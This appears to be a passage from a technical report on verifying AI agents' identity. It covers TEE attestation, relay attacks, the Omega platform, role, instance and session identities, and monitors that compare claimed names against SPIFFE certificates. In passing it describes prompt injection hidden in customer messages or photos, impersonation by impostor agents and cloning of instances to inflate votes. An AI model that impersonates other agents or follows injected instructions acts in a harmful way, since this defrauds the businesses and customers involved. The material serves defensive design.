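All three methods show when a report was signed, but not when the software was measured. A server that started in March can sign a fresh report in December, and the report will contain the hash taken in March. The software can also change a moment after signing. Checking more often leaves less time for such changes between checks, but each check takes time. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) says a remote attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more and proposes one every 60 seconds for agents in healthcare. Sharma's design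 would also tie an agent's permission to act to both its SPIFFE identity and its TEE measurement, but nobody has tested the design on the intended hardware.

### Tying the report to the connection

In a relay attack, a thief might connect to the payment processor from an ordinary laptop and claim to be the refund agent. The processor sends a nonce, which the thief passes to the retailer's real server. The server returns a genuine report containing that nonce, and the thief forwards it to the processor. The chip is genuine, the measurement is right and the report is seconds old, but the processor is talking to the laptop.

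To prevent it, the report must include the key that protects the connection. The refund agent generates a key pair inside its confidential virtual machine and supplies a hash of the nonce and the public key for the hardware to sign:

report data = H(nonce ‖ public key)

The processor then accepts the report only if the other end of the connection proves that it holds the matching private key. The thief can still obtain the report but cannot use the key in it. If the thief supplies a different key, the hash no longer matches.

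The security of an attested connection also depends on which key the attestation report covers. If it covers a long-lived certificate key, anyone who steals that key can pair it with fresh, genuine evidence on a different machine. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this by attesting the temporary key that the server creates for each TLS connection and holding back a customer's data until the check succeeds. They studied customers who send secrets to a protected service, but the same reasoning applies when a service checks an agent. One-kilobyte requests took 57–66% less time with their system than with an existing gateway that puts one encrypted connection inside another.

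*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs for combining attestation with TLS, one from Intel and the other a draft IETF standard. Both replace the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, which describes a server's configuration but not which server the customer meant to reach. Sardar and colleagues found that an attacker could divert the connection to a different server. The safest approach is to check an ordinary certificate as well as the evidence, and to confirm that both belong to the same endpoint.

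Deployed products had a related flaw. In January 2026, three researchers told an IETF working group that every current product that exchanges evidence while setting up a TLS connection was vulnerable to relay attacks. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists the company's own product as vulnerable, along with Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the fault lies in how products linked the evidence to the network session, not in the hardware. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells an alternative, but the argument seems right for relay attacks, because the thief in the example never had to forge a report.

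*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a different test for systems in which one program receives the verifier's request and another produces the evidence. Each program derives a key from the hardware it is running on. One encrypts the nonce and the other decrypts it. Decryption works only if both programs are on the same machine, so it fails if an attacker has passed the request to another machine.

### Omega, an attested platform for agents

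*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) combines most of these techniques in Omega, a system for running AI agents on a cloud whose operator may be hostile. Omega runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to separate the agents from the software that supervises them. The agents share a machine because each confidential virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server can run only about 500.

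It measures far more than a container image. The evidence covers:

- the supervising software, the kernel and the GPU
- the agent's code
- the language model and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise it
- the policies that restrict the agent's actions
- the user's input and the agent's result

Because Omega runs the model itself, its evidence would reveal a change to the model, which SPIRE's image hash can miss.

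Measuring all this for every request would be slow, since a model's weights can fill many gigabytes. Omega therefore uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. On first contact, the user sends a nonce and receives a hardware report that contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key. The user checks the report and uses the key to set up an encrypted channel. When an application first runs, Omega measures its code, model and policy and keeps the measurements in protected memory. For later requests, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with the stored ones and a fresh nonce.

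| What Omega attests | When | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | First contact | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | First use | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | First use | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output | Every request | About 0.2 seconds |

If the steps run one after another, attestation takes about 26 seconds for the first request and about 0.2 seconds for each later one. Attestation for ten requests would take less than half a minute with Omega's method, compared with more than four minutes if each request required full attestation.

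The test server had two 96-core AMD processors, 1.5 terabytes of memory and one H100 GPU. Agents based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model carried out tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic work on websites such as shops and forums. Bodea and colleagues left out two of WebArena's six sites for technical reasons. They compared Omega with three conventional arrangements.

| Compared with | Time per turn | Start-up | Peak memory |
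|---|---|---|---|
| One container per agent | 36% longer | 3.3 times slower | 1.54 GiB more |
| One ordinary virtual machine per agent | 7% longer | 65 times faster | 5.7 times less |
| One confidential virtual machine per agent | 5–20% shorter | 181 times faster | 10.6 times less |

Bodea and colleagues conclude that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential systems. That is roughly true of virtual machines but not of containers, which the retailer uses now. The times per turn also exclude calculating measurements.

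More importantly, the prototype lacked two central parts of the design: separation by privilege level and trusted boot, which measures the supervising software as it loads. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a small test that the separation would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That seems plausible, since language models take up most of the time, but nobody has yet measured the complete system.

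A proof of the protocol, made with the automated proof tool Tamarin, shows that if a user accepts Omega's evidence, the result came from a genuine Omega system, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are sound, and the design treats physical attacks as out of scope.

### Deployment in 2026

Many organisations are trying this hardware, but few have built it into complete agent systems. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC, in which 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. The survey covered confidential computing in general, so the share using it for agents is presumably smaller.

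Forough and colleagues consider several hardware components mature enough for targeted use, but found no established framework that combines them into a secure system for agents. The two main protocols agents use to communicate, MCP (for tools) and A2A (for other agents), do not include attestation. They describe Omega as one of the more complete attempts, though it does not fully solve freshness or how to trace results through long chains of agents.

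Chains of agents are difficult to verify because attestation normally involves two parties. The refund agent may have checked the agent that reads photographs, which may have checked a third agent. The processor cannot conclude from its own check of the refund agent that the third agent is sound. It would need to know what each agent checked, how recently, and whether that agent had authority to check on the processor's behalf. Forough and colleagues found no current TEE that supports this kind of reasoning.

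For now, the retailer could reasonably run its refund agent in a confidential virtual machine and let the payment processor verify the agent directly. To extend the same assurance to every agent and tool involved in a refund, the retailer would have to build much of the system itself.

### Manufacturers, reference values and time

Hardware attestation depends on trusting the manufacturer. The verifier accepts a report because the manufacturer has certified the key that signed it. If someone copied keys at the factory, or persuaded the manufacturer to certify a false one, forged reports would pass every check. Relying parties can do little to inspect how the manufacturer protects and certifies keys.

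The manufacturer's certificate also covers every genuine chip, including one in a thief's own server. The thief could run an exact copy of the retailer's software there, and it would produce the same measurements. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that an organisation can have its verifier trust only the keys of its own devices, or run its own endorser to vouch for them.

Reference values need constant maintenance because, like SPIRE's image hashes, they change with every release. Kernel and firmware updates can change them too, and the cloud provider makes some of those updates on its own schedule. If the list is out of date, the verifier rejects sound machines, but if the retailer leaves old values on it to avoid this, the verifier keeps accepting versions with known flaws. A hash is also meaningless to outsiders who cannot connect it with source code or a published release, which is one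 reason Thijsman and colleagues favour open-source firmware.

The evidence also mostly describes software at the time it loaded. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running refund agent, or a customer whose message contains hidden instructions for the model, may leave all the agent's measurements unchanged. Omega's measurements of each input and result would record such a message but would not identify it as an attack.

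### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from TEEs on current server chips but require physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that on Intel SGX and TDX, an attacker can obtain the key that signs attestation reports and then forge them. AMD's signing key is in a separate component and remained safe, according to Thijsman and colleagues, but one of the attacks could still bypass the measurement checks.

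The damage can extend beyond the machine under attack. If the payment processor accepts reports from any genuine chip, a thief needs only one chip's key, and that chip can be anywhere in the world. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes how an attacker with such a key can redirect a connection meant for a particular cloud provider to a compromised machine.

Manufacturers regard such attacks as out of scope because they did not design their products to withstand a hostile owner with access to the hardware. This leaves customers unprotected if they bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the company that owns the server. A full repair requires changes to the processors, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for them in 2026.

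The practical response has been to check who controls the machine. Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, certificates in which an owner signs the identifiers of its machines. AMD already offered cloud providers a signing key that ties a report to the provider. Each scheme works only with its maker's chips, so Sakurai designed TEE Anchor to work with Intel, AMD and Arm. An organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks it against the identifier in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from a chip elsewhere fails because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines.

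Sakurai works for a confidential computing company, and TEE Anchor is still a prototype, but the principle is sound and similar to what Birkholz and colleagues advise. However, the approach brings back some of the trust the hardware was supposed to remove. The payment processor no longer has to trust the cloud provider's administrators with the refund agent's memory, but it has to trust the provider to control who can physically reach its servers.

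## When two workloads count as the same agent

Suppose the payment processor receives two requests in the same second from two machines, both with a valid SVID for `spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent`. The retailer runs forty copies of its refund agent, so this is probably normal. If it ran only one copy, the same requests would suggest that someone had stolen a credential. A monitor can't flag an identity as duplicated until somebody has decided how many workloads may hold it, and that depends on what the identity refers to.

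### Role, instance and session

A role identity refers to a job, such as handling the retailer's refunds, and any copy doing that job may use it. An instance identity refers to one running copy, such as the container that started at 09:14. A session identity refers to one task for one user, such as a particular customer's complaint about damaged shoes. One instance may handle hundreds of sessions a day.

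Each level needs its own uniqueness rule. In the table, *n* is the number of running instances that use an identity at a given moment.

| Level | Uniqueness rule | When the identity ends |
|---|---|---|
| Role | *n* ≤ *N*, where the operator chooses *N*, and every holder runs in an approved place | When the operator retires the job |
| Instance | *n* ≤ 1, and no later instance ever receives the same identity | When the copy stops |
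| Session | *n* ≤ 1, and the holder changes only if the platform records a handover | When the task ends |

If *N* is 40, a forty-first refund container breaks the role rule even if its instance identity is unique. Two containers that share an instance identity break the instance rule even if no others are running. The operator also has to allow for updates when choosing *N*. Kubernetes by default may run up to 25% more copies than usual while it replaces old containers, so forty can briefly become fifty.

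The ban on reusing identities helps investigators trace each log entry to a single container. If Tuesday's container could reuse the identity of Monday's, an investigator might not be able to tell which of them issued a refund.

An agent with identities at all three levels also avoids the choice that Booth and colleagues posed between a fixed identity and one that changes with each task. Its role may last for years while its session changes with every customer.

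The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Amp already put a session or thread number in an environment variable, a setting that a program passes to the tools it starts. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a design that uses this number to trace changes that agents on engineers' laptops make in the company's AWS account. The company's identity provider adds the number to the token that the laptop presents to AWS. CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, can then show, for example, whether an engineer or an agent deleted a storage bucket, and in which session.

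Steele reasons that agents are generally not malicious and don't hide what they are. That seems reasonable for tracing an honest agent's mistakes. But any program on the laptop can set an environment variable, so the number is only a claim until something else confirms it. Steele treats proving it to the identity provider as a separate problem.

### Why copies look identical

Ten copies of the refund agent's image have identical measurements, and so does an eleventh copy on a thief's server. The verifier therefore needs only one reference value, but it can't tell from a measurement which copy produced it.

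Copies often share a SPIFFE ID too, because they usually satisfy the same selectors. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post by the networking software company Solo.io, describes the same result in Istio, which manages traffic between Kubernetes pods. Istio derives a pod's SPIFFE ID from its service account, so four replicas of a trading agent under one service account receive the same ID.

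To tell the copies apart, a monitor needs something that only one of them has. This could be a private key that the instance generated after it started, or an identifier that the platform assigned, such as the unique ID that Kubernetes gives each pod.

SPIRE's ordinary keys do not identify individual containers. The daemon generates one key pair for each registration entry, so all the refund containers on one machine receive the same certificate and private key. If the retailer spreads its forty containers over five machines, a monitor that counts keys will find five instances.

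Otsuka and colleagues describe how an operator could exploit this likeness through instance cloning. The operator could run hundreds of simultaneous instances under one agent identity, all presenting the same credential, to inflate the number of participants in a vote or a reputation system. The operator would need only enough computing power to run the instances and would not have to recruit human accomplices.

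Cloning an agent can break different rules depending on what the operator copies. If the copy includes the private key, two instances share one instance identity. If the operator copies only the software and each copy obtains a fresh key, every instance identity is unique, and only counting the instances that hold the role will reveal the extra copies.

Trusted hardware helps much more with copied keys than with copied software. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can run the same protected software on several machines, and a credential that depends only on the software's measurement would be valid for all of them. They list tying a credential to one running TEE and detecting replicas as an open research problem.

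They also say that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of instances without binding them to hardware. That is too strong for a retailer monitoring its own agents, because Kubernetes already has a list of the pods it started. The claim is more convincing when the operator wants to cheat, since the operator also controls the list.

### Hard cases

The table gives a reasonable policy for seven situations where "the same agent" is ambiguous. A load balancer is a program that distributes incoming requests among several copies of a service.

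| Situation | Role identity | Instance identity | Session identity | Evidence that could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten replicas behind a load balancer | Persists, with ten holders | Splits into ten | One for each task | The platform's list of copies, or a key for each |
| Restart | Persists | Ends, and a new one begins | Ends, unless the agent resumes from saved work | Start time, container ID, new key |
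| Move to another host | Persists | Persists if the running copy moves, ends if a new copy replaces it | Persists with the instance or after a recorded handover | The platform's record of the move |
| Restoring a snapshot | Persists | Ends, and the restored copy gets a new one | Ends | The platform's record of the restoration |
| Several agents in one process | Splits by agent | Splits by agent | One for each task | Nothing outside the process |
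| Sub-agent with its parent's credential | Splits | Splits | Splits, with a link to the parent's session | Platform evidence if the sub-agent has its own workload |
| New model or system prompt | Persists if the job is the same | Ends | Ends | Hashes of the model and instructions |

When an agent runs as several replicas, the load balancer may send a customer's second message to a different container, which moves the session from one instance to another. The platform should record this handover, or monitoring will show one session in two places.

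When Kubernetes replaces a container with a new one on another machine, administrators often say the container has moved. In a live migration, the same instance actually moves to a new address. The hypervisor copies a running virtual machine's memory, including any keys in it, to a new host and then stops the original. A thief with a copied key would also appear at a new address, so the monitor needs the hypervisor's record, or at least evidence that the old host has gone silent.

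The retailer could include the machine in the agent's name. *AWS Identity Document*, documentation from the vendor SPIRL, gives a template for SPIFFE IDs that contain an AWS account, a region and the ID of one virtual machine. An agent that starts on a different virtual machine gets a different name. This makes an unexpected move easy to notice, but one agent's history may be spread over many names, and containers on the same machine still need something else to distinguish them.

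Snapshots cause more serious trouble. A snapshot of a virtual machine can include its memory as well as its disk. Suppose the retailer takes one at 10:00, the refund agent pays a customer £180 at 10:05, and an administrator restores the snapshot at 10:10. The restored agent has a working key and the same software measurement as before, but no record of the payment, so it may pay again. If the original is still running, two instances now have the same key and measurement.

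The restored copy should therefore discard its old keys and obtain a new instance identity before it does any work. Some hypervisors help by giving the virtual machine a number that changes when it is restored. Keys in a physical TPM stay out of the snapshot, though a virtual TPM's keys may be in it.

When several agents share a process, giving each its own key achieves little, because the process can use every key. Unless the retailer separates the agents, it should assume that each one has the combined permissions of the group, and treat the agent names in its logs as unverified.

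A sub-agent that borrows its parent's credential creates a similar confusion even if it runs elsewhere. If the photo-reading agent uses the refund agent's token, the processor can identify only the refund agent. A customer could hide instructions in a photograph, and any resulting refund request would appear under the refund agent's name. The retailer also couldn't revoke the photo-reading agent's access without stopping refunds.

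The NIST post *Back to the Future* includes credential sharing among the old practices that "will only resurrect vulnerabilities", as quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. Giving the sub-agent its own credential, with a reference to the parent's session, would separate the two agents and preserve the connection between them.

How much an agent can change and still keep its name is partly a matter of convention. Otsuka and colleagues describe a strict approach, the Zero-Trust Identity Framework, which puts a hash of the model's parameters and the software version in the agent's identity document. Any change to either invalidates the identity. This rule would expose a secret substitution, but the refund agent would also lose its identity after a routine bug fix.

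A more practical rule would keep the role name as long as the job and permissions stay the same, record the exact version beside it, and start new instances after each change. The processor could then decide which versions to accept. The retailer can apply this rule to its own instructions, but not reliably to the model it rents, because the AI company could replace the model without telling anyone.

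### Agent identity and workload identity

If a platform can already identify workloads, it may seem unnecessary to identify agents separately. DataRobot, a vendor of software for building and running agents, says in *What a first-class agent identity actually is* that workload identity is enough under three conditions:

- Each agent corresponds to exactly one workload.
- An authoritative registry records which agents exist.
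- The identity survives restarts, pauses and moves.

When any of these fails, DataRobot recommends a separate agent identity on top of the workload's. It says they fail often, because agents are short-lived, move between workloads and start sub-agents with no workload of their own, but gives no figures. Its examples of the layered approach are Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. AgentCore keeps an agent's identity stable as the workloads underneath start and stop.

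Whether the refund agent meets the first condition depends on how "workload" is defined. Salowey and colleagues would call the forty containers one workload, so the agent and the workload correspond exactly. An engineer who counts each container as a workload would say the condition fails. Both descriptions are of the same system, which suggests that part of the dispute is about which level of identity people mean.

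Solo.io makes a more substantial objection, arguing that every replica of an agent needs its own identity. An agent's replicas, unlike those of an ordinary web service, are not interchangeable, it says, because each one's decisions depend on its conversations, its memory and the circumstances it runs in. In its example, one replica of a trading agent starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. while three others running the same code behave differently. The trades are within the agent's permissions, but an auditor who sees only a shared name can't tell which replica made them.

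The example is a good reason to record the instance in every log entry, but it does not show that the replicas need different permissions. In some systems, even the instance is too broad. If the refund agent clears its memory after each customer, its forty replicas may behave much alike, while two sessions on the same replica may differ greatly because one customer's message contained a prompt injection. An auditor would then learn more from the session identity than from the instance identity.

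South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation goes further and treats an agent's behaviour, as well as the workload it runs in, as relevant to its identity. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that behaviour can identify an agent, since the same prompt can lead to materially different actions on different occasions. They would instead use unusual behaviour as a reason to revoke a credential. That seems the better use for it, because strange behaviour is useful evidence that something has gone wrong, but the agent may still be the one it claims to be.

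DataRobot and Solo.io sell products in this area, so they have an interest in persuading customers that existing identity systems are insufficient, but the hard cases support a limited version of their view. Workload identity can distinguish between roles, and also between instances if each has its own key, but it cannot by itself distinguish between sessions or between agents that share a process.

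### Giving each instance a SPIFFE name

SPIFFE already allows names for individual instances, and Solo.io suggests adding an instance number to the end of the path. The retailer's containers might then be named `spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent/instance/001`, `spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent/instance/002` and so on.

Solo.io asks how anyone could write access policies for names that software creates as it runs. The retailer could write one policy for every name that begins with `spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent/` and use the last part only for logging and for revoking a single instance. But some software accepts only exact names, and the payment processor would have to know how the retailer arranges its paths.

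Giving each container its own identity would also add operational work, because SPIRE would need an entry for every container, with a selector that only that container satisfies. A pod's unique ID would work, but it doesn't exist until Kubernetes creates the pod, so the retailer can't register it in advance. An automated tool would have to create the entry afterwards, and the container would have no certificate until its daemon found the entry.

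If each of the forty containers lasted ten minutes, the tool would create 5,760 entries a day. If it deleted old entries promptly, only about forty would have to exist at once. The processor could also learn from the names how many copies the retailer runs and how often it replaces them, which the retailer might prefer to keep private.

A simpler option is for the retailer to keep the shared SPIFFE ID and have its own systems log the pod's unique ID with each request. The retailer could then trace a suspicious refund to one container, but the processor would have to ask the retailer which container it was.

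### NIST's tenets and the AWS preview

In October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which sets out ten principles for identifying agents and controlling their access. More than 600 responses to the earlier concept paper helped shape the principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

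The tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. A sub-agent that uses its parent's credential would not meet this standard. The tenets also call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. Temporary access fits well with session identities, which end when a task does.

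These principles don't settle how finely to divide agents. The retailer could plausibly satisfy them by treating its refund agent as one accountable identity or as forty, although a separate identity for each instance would make it easier to revoke one copy. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems.

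Programs on AWS, Amazon's cloud, get their permissions by assuming an IAM role, a named set of permissions in the company's access system. Several agents often use the same role. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes an Amazon preview feature that distinguishes between agents sharing a role.

The service that runs a workload supplies the attestation evidence, which AWS uses to assign the workload an identity. Customers can write access policies for that identity and find it in CloudTrail. The workload can also present the identity to outside services in a SPIFFE-compliant certificate or JWT, so the retailer's payment processor could check it too.

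The AWS preview works with Amazon's Kubernetes service and AgentCore. According to the Taiwanese news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), AWS compares facts about the workload's environment with an identity template before it issues a credential. The template and the facts it uses presumably determine whether forty replicas share one name or each receive their own.

JWTs from the preview last at most one hour. Certificates last twelve hours by default, and customers can reduce this to one hour. 林 adds that the service checking the credential can impose a tighter limit, as short as fifteen minutes. The twelve-hour default is long for an instance identity. If a refund container runs for ten minutes, its certificate could stay valid for more than eleven hours after the container has gone, and anyone who had copied the private key could keep using the certificate.

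Amazon also allows one agent to have more than one identity. AWS's *Understanding agent identities*, AgentCore documentation that predates the preview, suggests creating several for an agent that runs in different environments. The retailer could give its test and live refund agents separate identities, even if both ran identical code.

Sub-agents may be harder for Amazon to separate. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that the company's new AWS IAM for Agents will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. The hosting service can supply separate evidence for a sub-agent that runs in its own container. If the sub-agent is just another conversation inside its parent's process, the service detects one workload, and only the software that runs the two agents can tell them apart.

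## Checking a claim against the attested identity

The retailer also runs a billing agent and a search agent, and all three agents send requests to an internal order service. Suppose a request arrives with "refund-agent" in its sender field, but the certificate on the connection belongs to the billing agent. The message is well formed and the certificate is valid, so the order service will detect the mismatch only if it compares the sender field with the certificate.

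### Where claims and evidence appear

An agent's name can appear in many places without any evidence behind it.

| Where the claim appears | Example | Why it is only a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | A published file that describes the refund agent and its skills | Anyone can publish a file |
| OAuth client ID | `refund-agent` in a request for a token | Client IDs are not secret |
| Message field | `sender: refund-agent` | The sender fills it in |
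| Environment variable | A session number that a coding agent passes to its tools | Any program on the machine can set one |
| Log entry | "refund-agent looked up order 5512" | The agent wrote the entry |

The attested identity appears in fewer places. The order service can read it from the SVID on the connection or from a verifier's signed result. It may also be in the platform's audit log, where the cloud provider or Kubernetes records which workload made each call. That log is useful as evidence only if the agents can't write to it.

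Salowey and colleagues suggest that audit records include the time, the identifiers of the source and target workloads, the authentication method and the decision. They require a trace of every authenticated request, including refused ones. Refusals are especially useful to a monitor because a service that checks names properly will refuse most requests made under false names.

### Joining the two records

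A service that receives a message over the agent's own connection has the claim and the certificate together. A monitor usually works later, from logs, and may find them in different files. For example, the order service might write one log while the software that handles its encrypted connections writes another:

```
application log   14:02:07   request=7f3a   sender=refund-agent
connection log    14:02:07   request=7f3a   svid=spiffe://retailer.example/billing-agent
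```

The shared request number shows that both lines describe the same event, so the monitor can report a mismatch. The receiving side should generate this number. If the sender chose it, the billing agent could reuse a number from one of the refund agent's requests, and the monitor might pair the false claim with the refund agent's certificate.

A connection number also works if only one agent uses the connection. A hash of the sender's public key can link requests across connections, although SPIRE gives the same key to all the refund containers on one machine. Matching records by time and network address is a last resort, because two requests can arrive in the same millisecond and many containers can share an address.

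Some log lines will have no match. If a claim has no connection record, the request may have taken a route the retailer doesn't monitor, or a log may have lost an entry. The monitor should report unmatched lines, because discarding them would hide any agent that avoids the connection software.

### The comparison rule

The order service can check each request in five steps:

1. Authenticate the connection. Confirm that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that the certificate has not expired and that the sender holds the matching private key.
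2. Read the attested identity from the certificate, never from the message.
3. Look up that identity in the registry to find the names it may use.
4. Compare the claimed name with the permitted names.
5. Allow the request, flag it for investigation or refuse it.

A claimed name *c* matches an attested identity *a* when *c* ∈ *N*(*a*), where *N*(*a*) is the set of names the registry permits for *a*. The set may contain several names. For instance, the billing agent might still use "invoice-agent" in some messages because an older program expects that name.

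The lookup starts from the attested identity because the sender can't choose it. A service that starts from the claimed name might find a valid entry for the refund agent and never check that the sender is that agent.

The identities must also match exactly. Salowey and colleagues specify that two identifiers refer to different entities even if they differ only in their trust domain, so `spiffe://rival.example/refund-agent` does not identify the retailer's agent. Checking only the beginning of a name is risky because a rule that accepts anything starting with `spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent` would also accept `spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent-test`.

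### Five requests to the order service

On 3 December 2026, the retailer's registry contains these entries. The paths all belong to the trust domain `retailer.example`.

| Attested identity | Permitted names | Responsible team | Entry expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/refund-agent` | refund-agent | Customer service | 31 March 2027 |
| `/billing-agent` | billing-agent, invoice-agent | Finance | 31 March 2027 |
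| `/search-agent` | search-agent | Website | 30 November 2026 |

The order service receives five requests that day.

| Claimed name | Attested identity | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund-agent | `/refund-agent` | The claim matches | Allow |
| refund-agent | `/billing-agent` | The billing agent may not use this name | Refuse and alert the finance team |
| trial-agent | `/trial-agent` | The registry has no such agent | Refuse and find out who started it |
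| search-agent | `/search-agent` | The name matches, but the entry expired three days ago | Allow for one week and flag |
| billing-agent | None | The sender has an API key but no certificate | Refuse and record as unverified |

The trial agent has a genuine SVID because the retailer uses a tool that automatically registers every new pod with SPIRE. Nobody had to approve the agent first, so the retailer can't use SPIRE's entries as its registry of approved agents. The entries show only which workloads can obtain a name.

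Whether to accept the search agent's expired entry is a matter of policy. It helps shoppers find products and reads only sales totals from the order service, so a week's grace does little harm. The retailer would have more reason to refuse the request if the refund agent's entry had expired, because that agent can move money.

The request with only an API key may come from the real billing agent, running on an old server without SPIRE. There is no evidence that the claim is false, so the monitor should count such requests separately from mismatches. Otherwise a few old servers could produce hundreds of apparent impersonations a day.

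### Agent Cards and Kagenti

Agents that use A2A, the protocol for communication between agents, describe themselves in Agent Cards. A card gives an agent's name, network address and skills, and other agents can fetch it from a standard location, `.well-known/agent-card.json`. The refund agent could use these cards to find an agent that reads photographs, even if it didn't know that agent's name.

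Red Hat's *Who’s really calling?* (2026) compares an Agent Card to a business card, which anyone can print with the word "doctor" on it. The post describes how Kagenti, open-source software for managing agents on Kubernetes, ties each card to a workload. Kagenti works out the SPIFFE ID it expects from the agent's namespace and service account:

`spiffe://<trust-domain>/ns/<namespace>/sa/<service-account>`

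It then checks the card in four steps:

1. When the agent's pod starts, a setup program gets an SVID from SPIRE.
2. The program puts the card into a standard layout, so that differences in spacing or order can't affect the signature, and signs it with the SVID's private key.
3. The program adds the signature and the certificate chain to the card.
4. Kagenti checks the signature and the chain, reads the SPIFFE ID from the certificate and compares it with the expected one.

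If the identities differ, Kagenti's response depends on the mode an administrator has chosen. In audit mode, Kagenti records a warning but still treats the card as trusted, so other agents can find and call the impostor. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and, if network enforcement is on, cuts the workload off from other agents. Audit mode helps administrators find configuration mistakes before they block anything, but it offers no protection.

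The check can't distinguish between two agents that share a service account. If the retailer ran its refund and billing agents under an account called `payments`, both would have the SPIFFE ID `spiffe://retailer.example/ns/shop/sa/payments`. The billing agent could sign a card that described it as the refund agent, and the card would pass even in strict mode because the expected and actual identities would match. Alauda's *Security Architecture*, documentation from a company that distributes Kagenti, advises giving each agent its own service account for this reason.

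Alauda's version also leaves the security features off by default. Enabling them requires SPIRE and several other components, which Alauda describes as a substantial effort. Even with the features enabled, the default setting for encryption between agents accepts unencrypted connections, which carry no certificate to compare with a claim. Alauda recommends this setting for the rollout and a stricter one for production.

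Red Hat acknowledges that a compromised build system could put an altered card into a genuine workload. The workload would then sign the card with its real key, and every check would pass. Red Hat is exploring a second signature, added when the software is built, to show which build system produced the card.

Anyone can copy a signed card and serve it from another address, and the signature will still be valid, so a caller should also check that the identity in the card's signature matches the SVID on the connection. A card may also stay in use long after the short-lived certificate behind its signature has expired, so either Kagenti has to sign the card again or verifiers have to accept an expired certificate. Red Hat wants feedback on key rotation, among other topics.

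A valid card doesn't give an agent any permissions. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a newly deployed agent, `summarizer-everything`, would have no access until an administrator wrote a policy for it.

### When a proxy hides the caller

If the retailer puts a gateway in front of its order service, every request will arrive with the gateway's certificate. The comparison rule will then report a mismatch for every honest agent. Turning the check off for the gateway would be worse, because any agent behind it could claim any name.

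Salowey and colleagues say that a service must not assume the identity on the connection is the original caller's unless a protocol or policy establishes that. The two identities can legitimately differ, so the retailer's registry also needs to record which agents the gateway may forward requests for. Audit records should contain both identities where they are available and relevant.

Red Hat's demonstration shows that claimed and attested identities can differ greatly. A user called Alice asks an agent called `summarizer-tech` to summarise a document, and the request passes through several services.

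| Part of the journey | Certificate on the connection | Identity in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's browser to the user service | No SVID for Alice | Alice |
| User service to the agent service | User service | Alice, delegating to `summarizer-tech` |
| Agent service to the document service | Agent service | `summarizer-tech` and Alice |
| Document service to the policy service | Document service | `summarizer-tech` and Alice |

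None of the certificates contains the agent's name. The platform vouches for the service that hosts the agent, while a separate token server vouches for the agent's name and Alice's. Red Hat points out that a compromised service can't forge a token and that mutual TLS blocks stolen ones. A compromised agent service could still misuse the valid tokens it receives.

WIMSE, the IETF's project on workload identity, lets the refund agent identify itself to the order service through the gateway. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines a certificate for connections and an identity token that can travel inside messages. The agent sends the identity token with a proof token that it signs for that request. The order service can then check the gateway's certificate against its list of approved gateways and compare the claimed name with the identity in the agent's token.

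The gateway can still interfere with the message. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) warns that the proof leaves major portions of a request unprotected. The proof contains hashes of any tokens that carry the user's authority, so the gateway can't substitute another user's token unnoticed. But the standard fields don't include a hash of the message body, so a malicious gateway could change a refund from £180 to £1,800 without invalidating the proof. WIMSE's alternative, HTTP message signatures, can cover the body as well.

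Campbell and Schwenkschuster admit that recipients may struggle to reject reused proof tokens when several servers must share the list of tokens already seen. They also by default prohibit logging whole proof tokens. A monitor can instead log each token's unique number and use it to match the records from each end.

Proxies cause the same difficulty for hardware evidence. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Tirumaleswar Reddy explained that attestation tied to a TLS connection stops at the proxy, and proposed sending the evidence in message headers. One participant, citing a known vulnerability, objected that the evidence needs to be tied to the session. Reddy replied that a unique nonce would tie the evidence to the request.

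### Chains of agents

Suppose a manager authorises the refund agent to settle a complaint, and the refund agent asks the billing agent to check the original invoice. When the billing agent contacts the order service, the certificate it presents correctly identifies the billing agent but doesn't show that the manager or the refund agent was involved.

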